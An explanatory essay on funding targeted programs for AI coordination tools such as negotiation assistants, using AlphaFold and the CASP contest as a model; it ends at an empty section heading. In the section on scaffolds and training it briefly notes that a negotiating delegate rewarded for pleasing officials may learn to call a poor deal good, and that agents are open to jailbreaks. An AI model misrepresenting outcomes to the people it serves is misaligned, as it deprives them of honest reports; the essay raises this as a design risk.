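# Targeted programs to build narrow AI tools for coordination

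## The idea of building protective AI tools first

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. The idea comes from research on catastrophic risk, where it was first applied to nanotechnology and biotechnology. More recently, several writers have applied it to artificial intelligence, reasoning that some uses of AI could help people manage the dangers of other uses. The uses they favour include coordination tools, which help separate parties foresee problems, negotiate, design joint arrangements or check that everyone is keeping to them.

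One way to get such tools early is to fund a targeted program to advance one chosen application, with its own team, data and test of success. The model for such a program is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold had plentiful data and a clear measure of success, but forecasting or treaty verification may have neither.

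### From nanotechnology to AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects. Bostrom argued that a world of many independent states probably cannot suppress a technology with large commercial value, and that with something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can sometimes influence how fast technologies develop, and therefore the order in which they arrive. So he recommended holding back dangerous technologies and advancing beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers. He also recommended advancing information technology and surveillance, partly because they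 make regulation easier to enforce, which is an early form of the argument for verification tools. He included superintelligence among the technologies to advance because it could help against every other risk.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) reworked the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. Their main precedent is climate policy, where advances in low-emission technology have limited the harm from older technology. They sort protective technologies into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, gives examples in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as coded locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave it basically unchanged but reduce the harm it does, as seat belts do in car crashes.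 Substitute technologies replace it, as solar power can replace coal. Sandberg classes tools for monitoring compliance, including verification methods, as safety technologies.

The principle is usable only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can also change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable", and they kept both conditions in the peer-reviewed version, renamed *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). According to Sandberg, foresight works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and worst when its effects pass through several stages or the technology is general-purpose. Both difficulties apply to AI coordination tools. A forecast prevents a problem only if someone with power reads it, believes it and acts, and AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be.

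Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the idea to a wider technical audience as "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin credits the earlier literature but adds a political condition: a protective technology should not work by giving power to a central authority. In the sequel, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin considers what happens when one part of the combination is missing. Without the preference for defence, attack is easy even if technology is decentralised, and somebody eventually takes over as protector. Without decentralisation, the central authority becomes a source of risk. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. Several of Buterin's favoured examples are effectively coordination tools, including prediction markets, where people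 trade on the outcome of events, and Community Notes, which attaches corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them.

### The argument for AI applications

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for building protective AI tools first. Its publisher, Forethought, is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument has four steps, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

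The case for building protective AI tools first begins with the claim that some applications of AI reduce risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list forecasting systems, automated negotiation, treaty verification and automated safety research, among others. Few people would dispute that a good version of each could help.

People can also change when these applications arrive. General progress in AI will eventually make most of them possible, and companies will build the profitable ones, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But companies take time to build products and neglect some applications. Forethought guesses that a targeted effort may speed up commercially obvious products by only weeks or a few months, and applications that few firms have reason to build by many months or even years. History offers some evidence that such speed-ups are possible. Sandberg thinks the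 Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, though they took a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget and were driven by an arms race. Solar power is a more useful precedent for a modest program. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total shipped, so early buyers who paid high prices helped cheap modules arrive sooner.

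A small change in timing can reverse the order in which a danger and its remedy arrive. Suppose that AI systems able to carry out AI research without human help appear in June 2029, and that a tool two states could use to check each other's promise to restrict such systems is ready in December 2029. The states would then go six months without a tool they need. If a targeted program brings the tool forward by nine months, to March 2029, they have it three months before they need it, even though the AI systems still appear in June.

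A nine-month speed-up changes the order only if the tool would otherwise have arrived up to nine months after the danger it protects against. If the tool was going to be early anyway, the program increases its lead. If it was going to be two years late, the program cuts the exposed period from 24 months to 15, which helps but doesn't change the order. If every gap from three years early to three years late is equally likely, the program has a one in eight chance (9 months out of 72) of changing the order. The claim that small speed-ups could be crucial is therefore best read as describing a modest chance of a large benefit.

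The tool in this example could still come too late, for two reasons. First, it must be in use before the dangerous systems arrive, and states may need most of a year to test a tool before they rely on it. Second, if work on the tool also sped up the dangerous systems by four months, they would arrive in February and the tool would again be late. Such an effect on general AI is called spillover. Cryptography is a real case of the same race, with less risk of spillover. Sandberg describes how the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to get quantum-safe encryption into place before quantum computers can break most of the encryption now in use.

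The last step in the argument is that acceleration needs no consensus, because one willing group is enough. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contrasts this with delay, which sets its advocates against people who want the technology and fails if another developer fills the gap. Sandberg uses the "unilateralist's curse" to explain why one group is enough. If twenty actors can each release a harmful technology, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same arithmetic favours a good project with twenty possible funders, each with a one-in-ten chance of seeing its value.

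This step is sound for building a tool but much weaker for using one. A single foundation can pay for a verification system, but both parties to a treaty have to accept the system's findings. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* says that people will need to trust AI arbitrators to be impartial before they agree to be bound by the rulings. The freedom to build also extends to tools that only look protective. The same piece calls generic acceleration of coordination technology "somewhat fraught" because cartels and coup plotters also need to coordinate.

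Another criticism is that the whole approach is too slow. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the argument goes, advancing good technologies will not suffice, and governments must also slow the bad ones. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism of the 2023 essay and largely accepts it. The 2025 essay supports legal liability for harm and, if that proves too weak, a capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. One version would let industrial AI chips run only while major international bodies keep signing a weekly authorisation. In the example above, this would delay the danger instead of bringing the tool forward. Forethought also includes delay among its strategies, but judges it less promising and less neglected. However, such a pause requires rival governments to agree and to believe each other,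 which is the problem that coordination tools are supposed to ease.

### Two developers who would both slow down

A coordination failure is an outcome that leaves every party worse off than another outcome they could have reached together. For example, suppose two AI developers both think the current pace is dangerous. If both slow down, each gets a result worth 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each would slow down if it were sure the other would too, since 4 is more than 3.

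Neither developer is sure that the other will slow down. If a developer thinks the other will do so with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, so slowing is better only when *q* is above two thirds. Two developers who each see a 60% chance that the other will slow down will therefore both race and end up with 2 each, even if neither has any malice. A tool that raised *q* to 80% for both would lead them to slow down without changing their aims.

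Developers might race even if they trusted each other to hold back. If racing alone were worth 5, each would race whatever the other did, and better information would not change that. Real rivalries may be of either kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of states racing for a risky technology, finds that when the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard refrains from using the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Restraint in that model depends on hostility and relative strength, and inspection would not remove the hostility or the differences in strength.

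Four kinds of tool would help the two developers at different points. The developers may disagree about how near the danger is, and a forecasting system with a strong public record could bring their expectations closer together. Mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested behaviour produces a desired outcome, would then help them set terms. In the harder case, where racing alone has a payoff of 5, an enforceable fine of more than 1 makes slowing the better reply to a rival who slows, so the conflict becomes a problem of trust again. Policy simulation would test the terms on artificial firms before real ones sign, and might show, for example, that a cap on the size of a training run leads developers to split one run into several. Verification would establish whether a party is keeping to the agreement, which directly affects *q*. Forethought's 2025 list includes forecasting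 and treaty verification. The later *Sketches* includes designing and testing rules under the label "charter tech", as tools for anticipating how governance decisions will play out.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

People who propose such tools often call them narrow, but they use the word for three kinds of system. A few terms help distinguish them. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training adjusts those values to raise or lower a chosen quantity, called the objective, such as the error in a prediction. A large language model is a model trained on vast amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next, and people can instruct it to do many tasks. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn a higher reward become more likely. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo improved this way by playing against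 itself. This was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas no such rule determines whether a treaty was good.

A *domain-trained model* learns only from data in its domain. A model that forecasts civil war, for example, might be trained only on past records of conflict, prices and rainfall. AlphaFold is narrow in this sense. A *fine-tuned general model* is a large language model that developers train further for one task. For forecasting, they might train it on thousands of past questions whose answers are now known. A *scaffolded general model* is a large language model used without further training inside a program called a scaffold. A forecasting scaffold might search the news, ask the model the same question ten times and average the answers.

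The approaches differ first in the data they need. A domain-trained model begins with no knowledge, so it must learn everything from domain data. Fine-tuning needs less data because the model already contains a good deal of knowledge about politics and economics, but it still needs an objective. A scaffold can work without training data, though its builders need a way to test whether it helps.

Protective tools also differ in how much they might advance general AI. A model trained only on conflict records cannot write code or assist AI research, so it can advance general AI only through the techniques and people involved in building it. Training a language model to reason better about uncertain events might well improve its reasoning on other subjects.

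Better general models affect the three approaches differently. A better general model competes with a domain-trained model without improving it. Fine-tuning has to be repeated on each new model. A scaffold can use the new model immediately, but that model may already be able to do the task without the scaffold. Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make a scaffold's gains obsolete, but thinks the work can still be worthwhile if the gains come during a critical period. In its *Appendices*, Forethought prefers good datasets to scaffolding built around one model, because a dataset is more likely to remain useful when methods change.

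Most of the tools in the *Sketches* start from existing large language models. Like AlphaFold, each would focus on a single problem, but it would be a different kind of system.

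## What AlphaFold needed: data, an objective and a blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the sequence of amino acids should be enough to fix the shape. Calculating the shape proved very hard because a typical protein could in theory fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many for any computer to try. Finding a single shape in the laboratory can take years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a public contest in 2020, takes minutes or hours to predict a shape, and most of its predictions are about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

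### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold takes one protein's sequence as input. It first searches genetic databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). By comparing thousands of these sequences, a program can infer which amino acids are close together in the folded protein. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch, held together by their opposite charges. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein unless a second mutation reverses the other, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together.

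The network turns such clues into a shape in two stages. In the first, it builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it many times, partly using geometry. For example, if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. The second stage converts the table into positions for all the atoms except hydrogen. The program then feeds the result back through both stages several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

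The training objective was mainly to minimize the distance between the predicted and true positions of atoms in proteins of known structure. The team then ran the trained network on about 350,000 sequences from a database that doesn't include structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and known structures. This made the final system considerably more accurate.

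### The Protein Data Bank

The known shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that structural biologists set up in 1971. Berman and Burley describe how it grew in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (2025). Deposits were voluntary at first. In the 1980s, scientists who feared valuable data would be lost petitioned to make deposit a condition of publication. Most journals came to require it after new guidelines in 1989. The archive held 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by 2025.

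In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, says there were about 150,000 known protein structures, which was "just about enough" data for AlphaFold. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), gives about 170,000.

No AI project could have paid for this archive. Berman and Burley put the cost of replacing its contents in 2023 at about $21 billion, and RCSB PDB, the archive's American data centre, now says more than $23 billion. These figures are rough. RCSB PDB's *Impact* assumes an average of $100,000 per structure, while *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimated in 2014 that redoing the nearly 90,000 structures of the time might cost from $1 billion to $10 billion. Keeping the data is much cheaper, at about $420 to check and archive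 each new structure.

Training was cheap too. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), by a biologist who writes as couteiral and reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, estimates that the computing would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. That is less than the assumed cost of determining a single structure. The estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but training still cost far less than the data. Taxpayers and charities had already paid for the data over several decades, for other reasons. A program in a field without such an archive would have to pay for its own data or do without.

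### The CASP contest

Biologists also had a trusted way to tell whether a prediction method worked. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, in 1994. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose shapes a laboratory has just found, or is about to find, but has not made public, and send out only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to return predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory's results. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes the contest as double blind, because the teams don't know the shapes and the assessors don't know which team made which prediction.

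The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The score, by the formula in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, is the average of the four percentages:

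GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 75% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 97% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 90.5. According to the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), random predictions score around 20, predictions with roughly the right overall layout score about 50, and those with an accurate layout score about 70. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are also right. A score of 100 is practically impossible because the laboratory measurements contain errors too.

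AlphaFold 2's median score in the 2020 contest, CASP14, was 92.4 overall and 87.0 in the hardest category. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. According to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), the remaining differences above this threshold are about as large as experimental error would produce. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

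AlQuraishi had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. Sosnick (2023), who co-supervised the doctorate of AlphaFold's lead developer, John Jumper, reports a suggestion that AlphaFold was five or six years ahead of existing methods. Both are only judgements, but they suggest that when the data and the test already exist, a focused effort can bring an application forward by years.

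The result was credible because CASP kept the test structures secret. If a test is public and fixed, a team can try many versions of its method and submit the one that scores best, which may just be the luckiest. Suppose a team tries 1,000 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by a point. The best will appear about three points better than it really is. A team can't select its method this way when the structures are unpublished. AlQuraishi also points out that the 2020 targets were harder than those of the previous few contests, and that every other team did much worse on them.

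The contest was useful long before anyone won it so decisively. According to Sosnick, results had largely stopped improving by 2014, apart from gains due to larger databases. But in that year's contest, one laboratory used the clue from related sequences to predict a structure accurately without a similar protein to copy, and other teams could see that the idea worked. Methods also spread quickly. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) found in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that automatic servers in 2020 did about as well as the best entries in 2018, even though DeepMind submitted no server.

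Contests of this kind have helped in other fields too. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* is named after the linguist Mark Liberman's term for the approach, which has four elements: a precisely defined task, a standard public dataset, a numerical measure of success, and a ranking of the best methods. The biologist Erika DeBenedictis would add a fifth, the ability to produce new data on demand. This would bring the method closer to CASP, which uses new targets in every round. It would also let researchers who discover that they have been measuring the wrong thing collect data that suit a better measure.

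A common task may lead researchers to chase small gains in the score and dismiss work that doesn't improve it. The people who assemble the dataset often get less credit than those who top the ranking. A common task also needs a community that accepts the measure, and no single team can impose that acceptance.

### Hassabis's three conditions

Hassabis has turned DeepMind's experience into three conditions for choosing a problem. The first is that the problem amounts to a search through too many combinations to try one by one. The second is enough data to learn which combinations are plausible, or a simulator that can generate more data, and ideally both. The third is a clear objective to maximise or minimise.

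Go meets all three criteria, with about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, unlimited practice games and a clear winner. For proteins, AlphaFold had a large archive of known structures but no good simulator, because simulating the physics of even a moderate-sized protein is extremely demanding.

Hassabis gives minimising a natural system's free energy as an example of an objective, and proteins do tend to settle into a low-energy shape. Researchers spent years trying to find that shape directly, but their energy formulas were crude, and couteiral recalls that the search rarely succeeded because it ended in false minima. AlphaFold was instead trained to reduce the distance between its prediction and a known answer, which a computer could calculate exactly. Developers of a program in another field would likewise need an outcome they can measure thousands or millions of times at low cost, rather than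 one that is only good in principle.

In February 2026 Hassabis said that policy is harder because nobody can easily run the same experiment twice. A second laboratory can measure the same protein and should find the same shape, but a government that raises fuel duty during a recession can't repeat the year without the increase. Other governments may have raised fuel duty too, but with different prices, railways and voters, so a policy dataset may contain fewer comparable cases than its size suggests. Each case is also harder to score, because the policy's effect has to be judged against what would have happened without it, which nobody observes.

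### Where AlphaFold is less reliable

Even within biology, results are weaker when one of these ingredients is scarce. AlphaFold 2 is much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. In 2020 it also predicted only single proteins, although most proteins work in complexes with others. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found little overall progress that year in predicting complexes.

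AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, also predicts how proteins pair with other proteins, with DNA and RNA, and with small molecules such as drugs. But couteiral considers its predictions much less trustworthy than AlphaFold 2's. It tends to reproduce structures from its training data, and sometimes places atoms where they would overlap. The archive has grown from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to 240,000, many of them near-duplicates. Couteiral thinks this slow growth is part of the problem, but mainly blames the method's dependence on evolutionary clues. A synthetic drug has no evolutionary history, so there are no related sequences in which it and its target change together. This is one expert's view, and couteiral says Hassabis doesn't think data is the obstacle.

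Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind sister company that develops these later models, has raised $2.6 billion from outside investors, but couteiral sees only marginal improvement for that investment. Its newest system does show real gains on some hard cases.

Blind tests of drug binding have also been less dependable. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) reports that several earlier contests had closed before CASP took up the task in 2022. For the 2024 round, the organisers obtained 233 unpublished examples from two drug companies, which own much of the relevant data. Hassabis says entire cells are harder still because they involve cascades of interactions among more than two molecules.

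### Five questions for any domain

The history of AlphaFold suggests five questions to ask before starting a similar program elsewhere. They leave out Hassabis's condition about the number of combinations because it helps show whether AI is needed, but not whether AI can succeed.

1. Is there data? A developer needs many past cases with the right answers attached, in a consistent format. Independent cases matter most. A thousand daily reports about one ceasefire are not a thousand ceasefires.

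2. Is there a simulator? A good one can make up for scarce data, as it did in Go. But a simulator with the wrong rules just produces wrong data in large quantities.

3. Is there an agreed objective? A computer must be able to calculate it cheaply, and the people who will rely on the tool must accept it as a measure of success. Rival states may agree that an inspection tool should catch violations and still disagree about how many false accusations are tolerable.

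4. Is feedback quick? A team that learns every month whether its predictions were right can correct its method 36 times in three years. A team that must wait five years can't correct it once. Some of this feedback should come from cases that the developers could not have seen.

5. Does the domain stay stable when people react to the tool? If they change their behaviour, the patterns in the data may stop holding.

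A "no" to one question need not rule out a tool, especially since data and a simulator can partly replace each other. The fifth question hardly arose for AlphaFold. DeepMind has published more than 200 million predictions of protein shapes, but predicting a protein's shape doesn't change how it folds. A pattern in structures from 1990 therefore still held in 2020, and success on unpublished structures was good evidence that the system would keep working after its release.

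People, by contrast, read predictions and act on them. Suppose a border clash has a 70% chance of happening this year if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast prompts precautions, and each ten points of forecast probability lowers the real chance by five points, so a forecast of *p* makes the real chance 0.7 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 70% reduces the chance of a clash to 35%, and over many similar cases the tool will seem badly overconfident. The only accurate forecast is about 47%, where *p* = 0.7 − 0.5*p*, but publishing it leaves a 47% chance of a clash instead of 35%. A developer who trains the tool only for accuracy will therefore push it towards the weaker warning, which prevents fewer clashes.

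Reactions can also make a forecast come true. If a trusted tool publishes a 5% chance that a bank will collapse, depositors leave their money in and the bank probably survives. If it publishes a 95% chance, they rush to withdraw and the bank probably fails. Either forecast would turn out to be accurate, so an accuracy score can't show which one the tool should have published.

Some people will try to defeat a tool. Suppose a fisheries inspectorate trains a model on satellite records and finds that boats switching off their transponders near a marine reserve are usually fishing illegally. Once captains learn this, the illegal boats will leave their transponders on and broadcast a false position. A blind test on old records would miss the problem, because the captains in those records didn't know about the model. The inspectorate could retrain it on new behaviour, but if captains adapt in a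 month and reliable records take a year to collect, the model will always be trained on outdated behaviour.

A tool can succeed even when people react to it. AlphaGo's opponents responded to every move it made, but it still won because the rules of Go limit the possible responses and it had encountered a great many of them while playing against itself. In other domains, developers would need a simulator with realistic reactions, or a test in which people know about the tool and have a reason to beat it.

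Secrecy is another defence. A single government can use it to protect its own forecasts or inspection methods, but it is much harder to maintain when two rivals share a coordination tool. Each will want to examine the tool before trusting it, and can then look for ways around it.

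## How a targeted program would work

A targeted program can speed up the development or adoption of a coordination tool by paying for data and tests, extra work on existing models, computing power, or help getting people to use it. Forethought describes all four methods and recommends choosing among them based on what is holding the tool back.

Suppose twelve districts share a river and must agree on how to divide the water in dry years. They have to settle ten issues, such as reservoir levels and compensation for lost crops, and each issue has four options. That makes 4¹⁰ possible agreements, or about a million, and a human chair might have time to consider only a dozen. Each district also has information it would rather keep from the others, such as how much water it could do without.

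Forethought sketches a negotiation assistant in which each district would have an AI delegate that reads the documents, questions officials and models what they want. The delegates would talk to a neutral AI mediator, which could receive private information without passing it on, and would look for agreements that everyone might accept. The assistant would be a general model with scaffolding and perhaps further training.

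### Data and graded tasks

The program could begin by buying records of past negotiations. Most parties keep theirs confidential, and a transcript doesn't show what people would have accepted. Researchers also have to label each offer and argument. The agenda of an AI summit held by Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes this labelling as costly and laborious, and lists a talk by Ray Friedman of Vanderbilt University on a language model for the task.

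Alternatively, the program could pay people to play the districts. Each player would get a private sheet showing how many points every option is worth to them. A thousand four-hour exercises, each with twelve players paid $25 an hour, would cost $1.2 million. Because the organisers know every sheet, a computer can find the best possible agreement and grade the actual one against it. If the best agreement is worth 600 points more than no deal and the players gain 420, they have captured 70% of the possible gain. If they gain 510 with an assistant's help, they have captured 85%. The grade should also include the smallest gain to any district, since an agreement could reach 510 by ruining one of them.

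Once the sheets exist, AI delegates can practise against each other as often as the developers like, much as AlphaGo did. *Scaling Trust*, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, includes a harder version of the task. Two agents receive different preferences over the same list of terms, and the one under test must get the best deal it can using fewer than one token (a fragment of text) for every ten terms. With 200 terms, it has fewer than 20 tokens, so it must work out which terms matter most. ARIA also asks, but does not answer, what the equivalent of CASP would be for an "AlphaStrategy", a system that finds good strategies as well as AlphaFold predicts protein shapes.

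The weakness of this approach is that real officials don't have points sheets. They may not know how much water they would give up for a new reservoir until somebody offers one, and they have to defend the result to voters. An assistant could therefore do well in the exercises and still fail in real negotiations over the river. The program would also need to follow some real agreements to see whether the districts kept them, which would take years.

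Few people have a reason to pay for such data. In *AI for science*, an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, the science funder Tom Kalil says that open datasets benefit a whole field but often do little for the team that makes them. Researchers therefore ask what dataset they could build with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million, rather than which dataset would transform their field. Even the modest set of exercises above would cost more than such a grant.

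### Scaffolds and further training

Here the program would spend mostly on engineers' time and access to models. A scaffold for the river talks would keep each district's secrets separate, determine when a delegate must check with its officials, and use ordinary software to calculate how much water each offer would provide. Developers could then train the delegates and mediator on the exercises with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for agreements that receive high grades. Together, the scaffold and training might let today's model do what would otherwise require the next generation of models.

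If developers reward a delegate for satisfying its officials, it may also learn to tell them that a poor deal is a good one. Forethought considers this problem unsolved, but thinks current models are good enough for many low-stakes uses.

Exaggeration is harder to train away. A district that could manage with 80 units of water may tell the mediator that it needs 100. According to Forethought, impossibility theorems imply that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, unless the designers give up many good deals. Forethought hopes, at best, for a system in which parties rarely gain by lying or can't easily tell when they would.

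The delegates may also manipulate each other. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) points out that agents who talk to outsiders are open to persuasion and to jailbreaks, messages that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. And if all twelve delegates and the mediator run on the same model, they will share its biases. A model that slightly favours cities over farms would bias every part of the negotiation towards cities, and the farmers' own delegates might not object.

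### Reserved computing power

A program can buy computing power or persuade a company or government to set some aside. Forethought expects this to matter more as AI takes over research and development, because whoever allocates the computing power will largely decide which applications improve first.

Computing power also helps when the tool is in use. Suppose it costs one cent to estimate how one district would view one agreement. Checking a shortlist of 1,000 agreements for all twelve districts would cost $120, and checking all million or so would cost about $126,000. The full check would be a small expense in settling a serious dispute over water, but too expensive for a village deciding where to put a bus stop.

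A wider search helps only if the assistant accurately estimates what the districts want. If its estimates contain errors, the agreement that looks best among a million may be the one it has overestimated most. Reserved computing power is also easy to take back, and a company that promised chips to the program may want them for a product launch, especially during the period of rapid progress when Forethought thinks the tool would matter most. And if each district pays for its own delegate, the richest can buy the best one. ARIA's plan includes computing credits and hardware for smaller teams in its contests, but the districts would need similar help in the negotiation.

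### Barriers to use

The remaining money could pay for a clear interface, security, legal advice and trials. Forethought suggests starting with minor disputes, such as one over office temperature. The river districts might start with a shared repair schedule, which would give officials experience with the assistant before they relied on it for decisions about their water.

This work can bring the tool into use sooner even if it doesn't improve the AI. Suppose the assistant will take 18 months to build, and the twelve councils will take 30 months to approve it if they start now. Spending more to finish the software in 12 months would not bring first use forward, but cutting the approval time to 20 months would bring it forward by ten months.

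The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument about software security in 2025. Proving that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been enormously expensive then, but IFP expected better AI models to make it affordable, perhaps suddenly. It therefore recommended measuring progress and fixing slow government procurement first.

However, some barriers exist for good reason. Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today. A program that persuaded the districts to use the assistant anyway could expose their secrets.

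### Who could run it

A company laboratory already has the models, chips and engineers. Kalil quotes a protein researcher who credited DeepMind's success partly to having everyone "rowing in the same direction", with 18 people sharing first authorship, which is very unusual in a university. But a company may abandon a tool that doesn't make money, and its neutrality is doubtful. If the parties were rival AI developers, none would want to confide in a mediator owned by another.

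Kalil suggests trying focused research organisations, which the scientist Adam Marblestone and others developed for work that suits neither companies nor universities. Each is a non-profit that builds one dataset or tool for everyone to use, with a full-time team, a budget in the tens of millions of dollars and a limited life, typically around five years. One of them develops Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and so gives AI developers an exact way to grade them. This form would suit a set of graded negotiations well, but the assistant less well, because somebody would have to keep updating it after the organisation closed.

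Governments can pay for public goods and change the rules that delay them. IFP cites Operation Warp Speed, the American program that combined guaranteed demand with faster regulation and helped produce a COVID vaccine in nine months, more than ten times faster than normal. Unlike COVID vaccines in 2020, negotiation assistants don't yet have trials with clear results or demand from almost every government.

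ARIA's Scaling Trust program is the closest existing example of a targeted program for coordination tools. It has £49.8 million to build tools that let AI agents negotiate and make secure agreements for their users, even with agents they have no reason to trust. In the February 2026 call, ARIA offered four to six tool-building teams £200,000 to £2 million each, for three months to a year. It also planned three research centres at about £2–3 million each, and four to twelve smaller research projects. ARIA wants to take the technology from mostly laboratory work (levels 3–5 on the nine-point technology readiness scale) to a working prototype in realistic conditions (level 7).

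The program also includes prizes. ARIA plans an "Arena" in which agents receive tasks and security rules, such as not leaking private data. It will grade them on how well they do the tasks and follow the rules, while rival "red teams" earn rewards for making them fail. ARIA now describes the Arena as a small economy in a physical space, where agents run organisations that trade, operate machines and sell real products. The contract to build it lasts up to three years and is worth up to £10 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the initial prize pool is £8 million.

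Prizes attract teams that a funder would not have thought to approach, and the funder pays only for success. But a prize's usefulness depends on how well entries are graded. Teams also need money before they win, so ARIA combines prizes with grants. ARIA is still unsure whether its budget can pay for the AI specialists it needs.

ARIA has also fallen behind schedule. In February 2026 it expected to open the Arena by the fourth quarter of that year, and it now expects to open it in early 2027. A delay of a few months is ordinary for a research program, but it is about as long as the speed-up Forethought thinks possible for commercially obvious tools.

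Philanthropic funds can start small, act faster than governments, and support tools that have no paying customers. So far, most of their support for coordination tools has gone to individual researchers and short pilot projects.

### What exists in 2026

ARIA has already funded a first set of projects. They followed a series of short exploratory studies between December 2025 and February 2026, which ARIA lists as complete. One of these studies, at the University of Cambridge, surveyed ways to verify supply-chain data cryptographically. ARIA expects to invite proposals in mid-2027 for getting the tools into use, and may pay for engineers to work inside partner organisations.

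The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that helps start new organisations, ran a twelve-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* in 2025. Fellows received stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to plan and pilot tools for coordination and better reasoning. An organiser wrote in Forethought's newsletter in early 2026 that several projects were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but that further fellowships were uncertain. A fellow could build a prototype of the river assistant in twelve weeks, but would need more time to test it on a real dispute.

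The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research more than tools. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that it chose 14 doctoral students from 240 applicants. Its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month fellowship it supported in Cape Town, where the ten fellows could work on topics including AI for human cooperation.

Other funders have invited applications. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power. Its latest round has a deadline of 31 October 2026, and one of the three calls in it covers coordination and accountability. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, took proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning until 30 January 2026, according to fundsforNGOs (2026).

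The Institute for Progress (IFP) mainly publishes proposals. Its collection *The Launch Sequence* contains project plans for preparing the world for advanced AI, and covers science and security more than coordination. Grantable, a grants database, counts 16 plans in the first edition, published in 2025, and notes that IFP excludes projects that markets or ordinary grants would support anyway. In January 2026 IFP asked for more plans. It pays authors $10,000 for each plan it publishes, introduces them to philanthropic funders and helps them find someone to lead the project, but publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it. Forethought's sketches are also proposals.

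None of these programs is building a tool specifically for negotiations between governments. ARIA's comes closest, but its agents are meant to represent all kinds of users, and its contests will reward commercial success. Its results might apply to diplomacy, but someone would have to test that separately.

### When better coordination does harm

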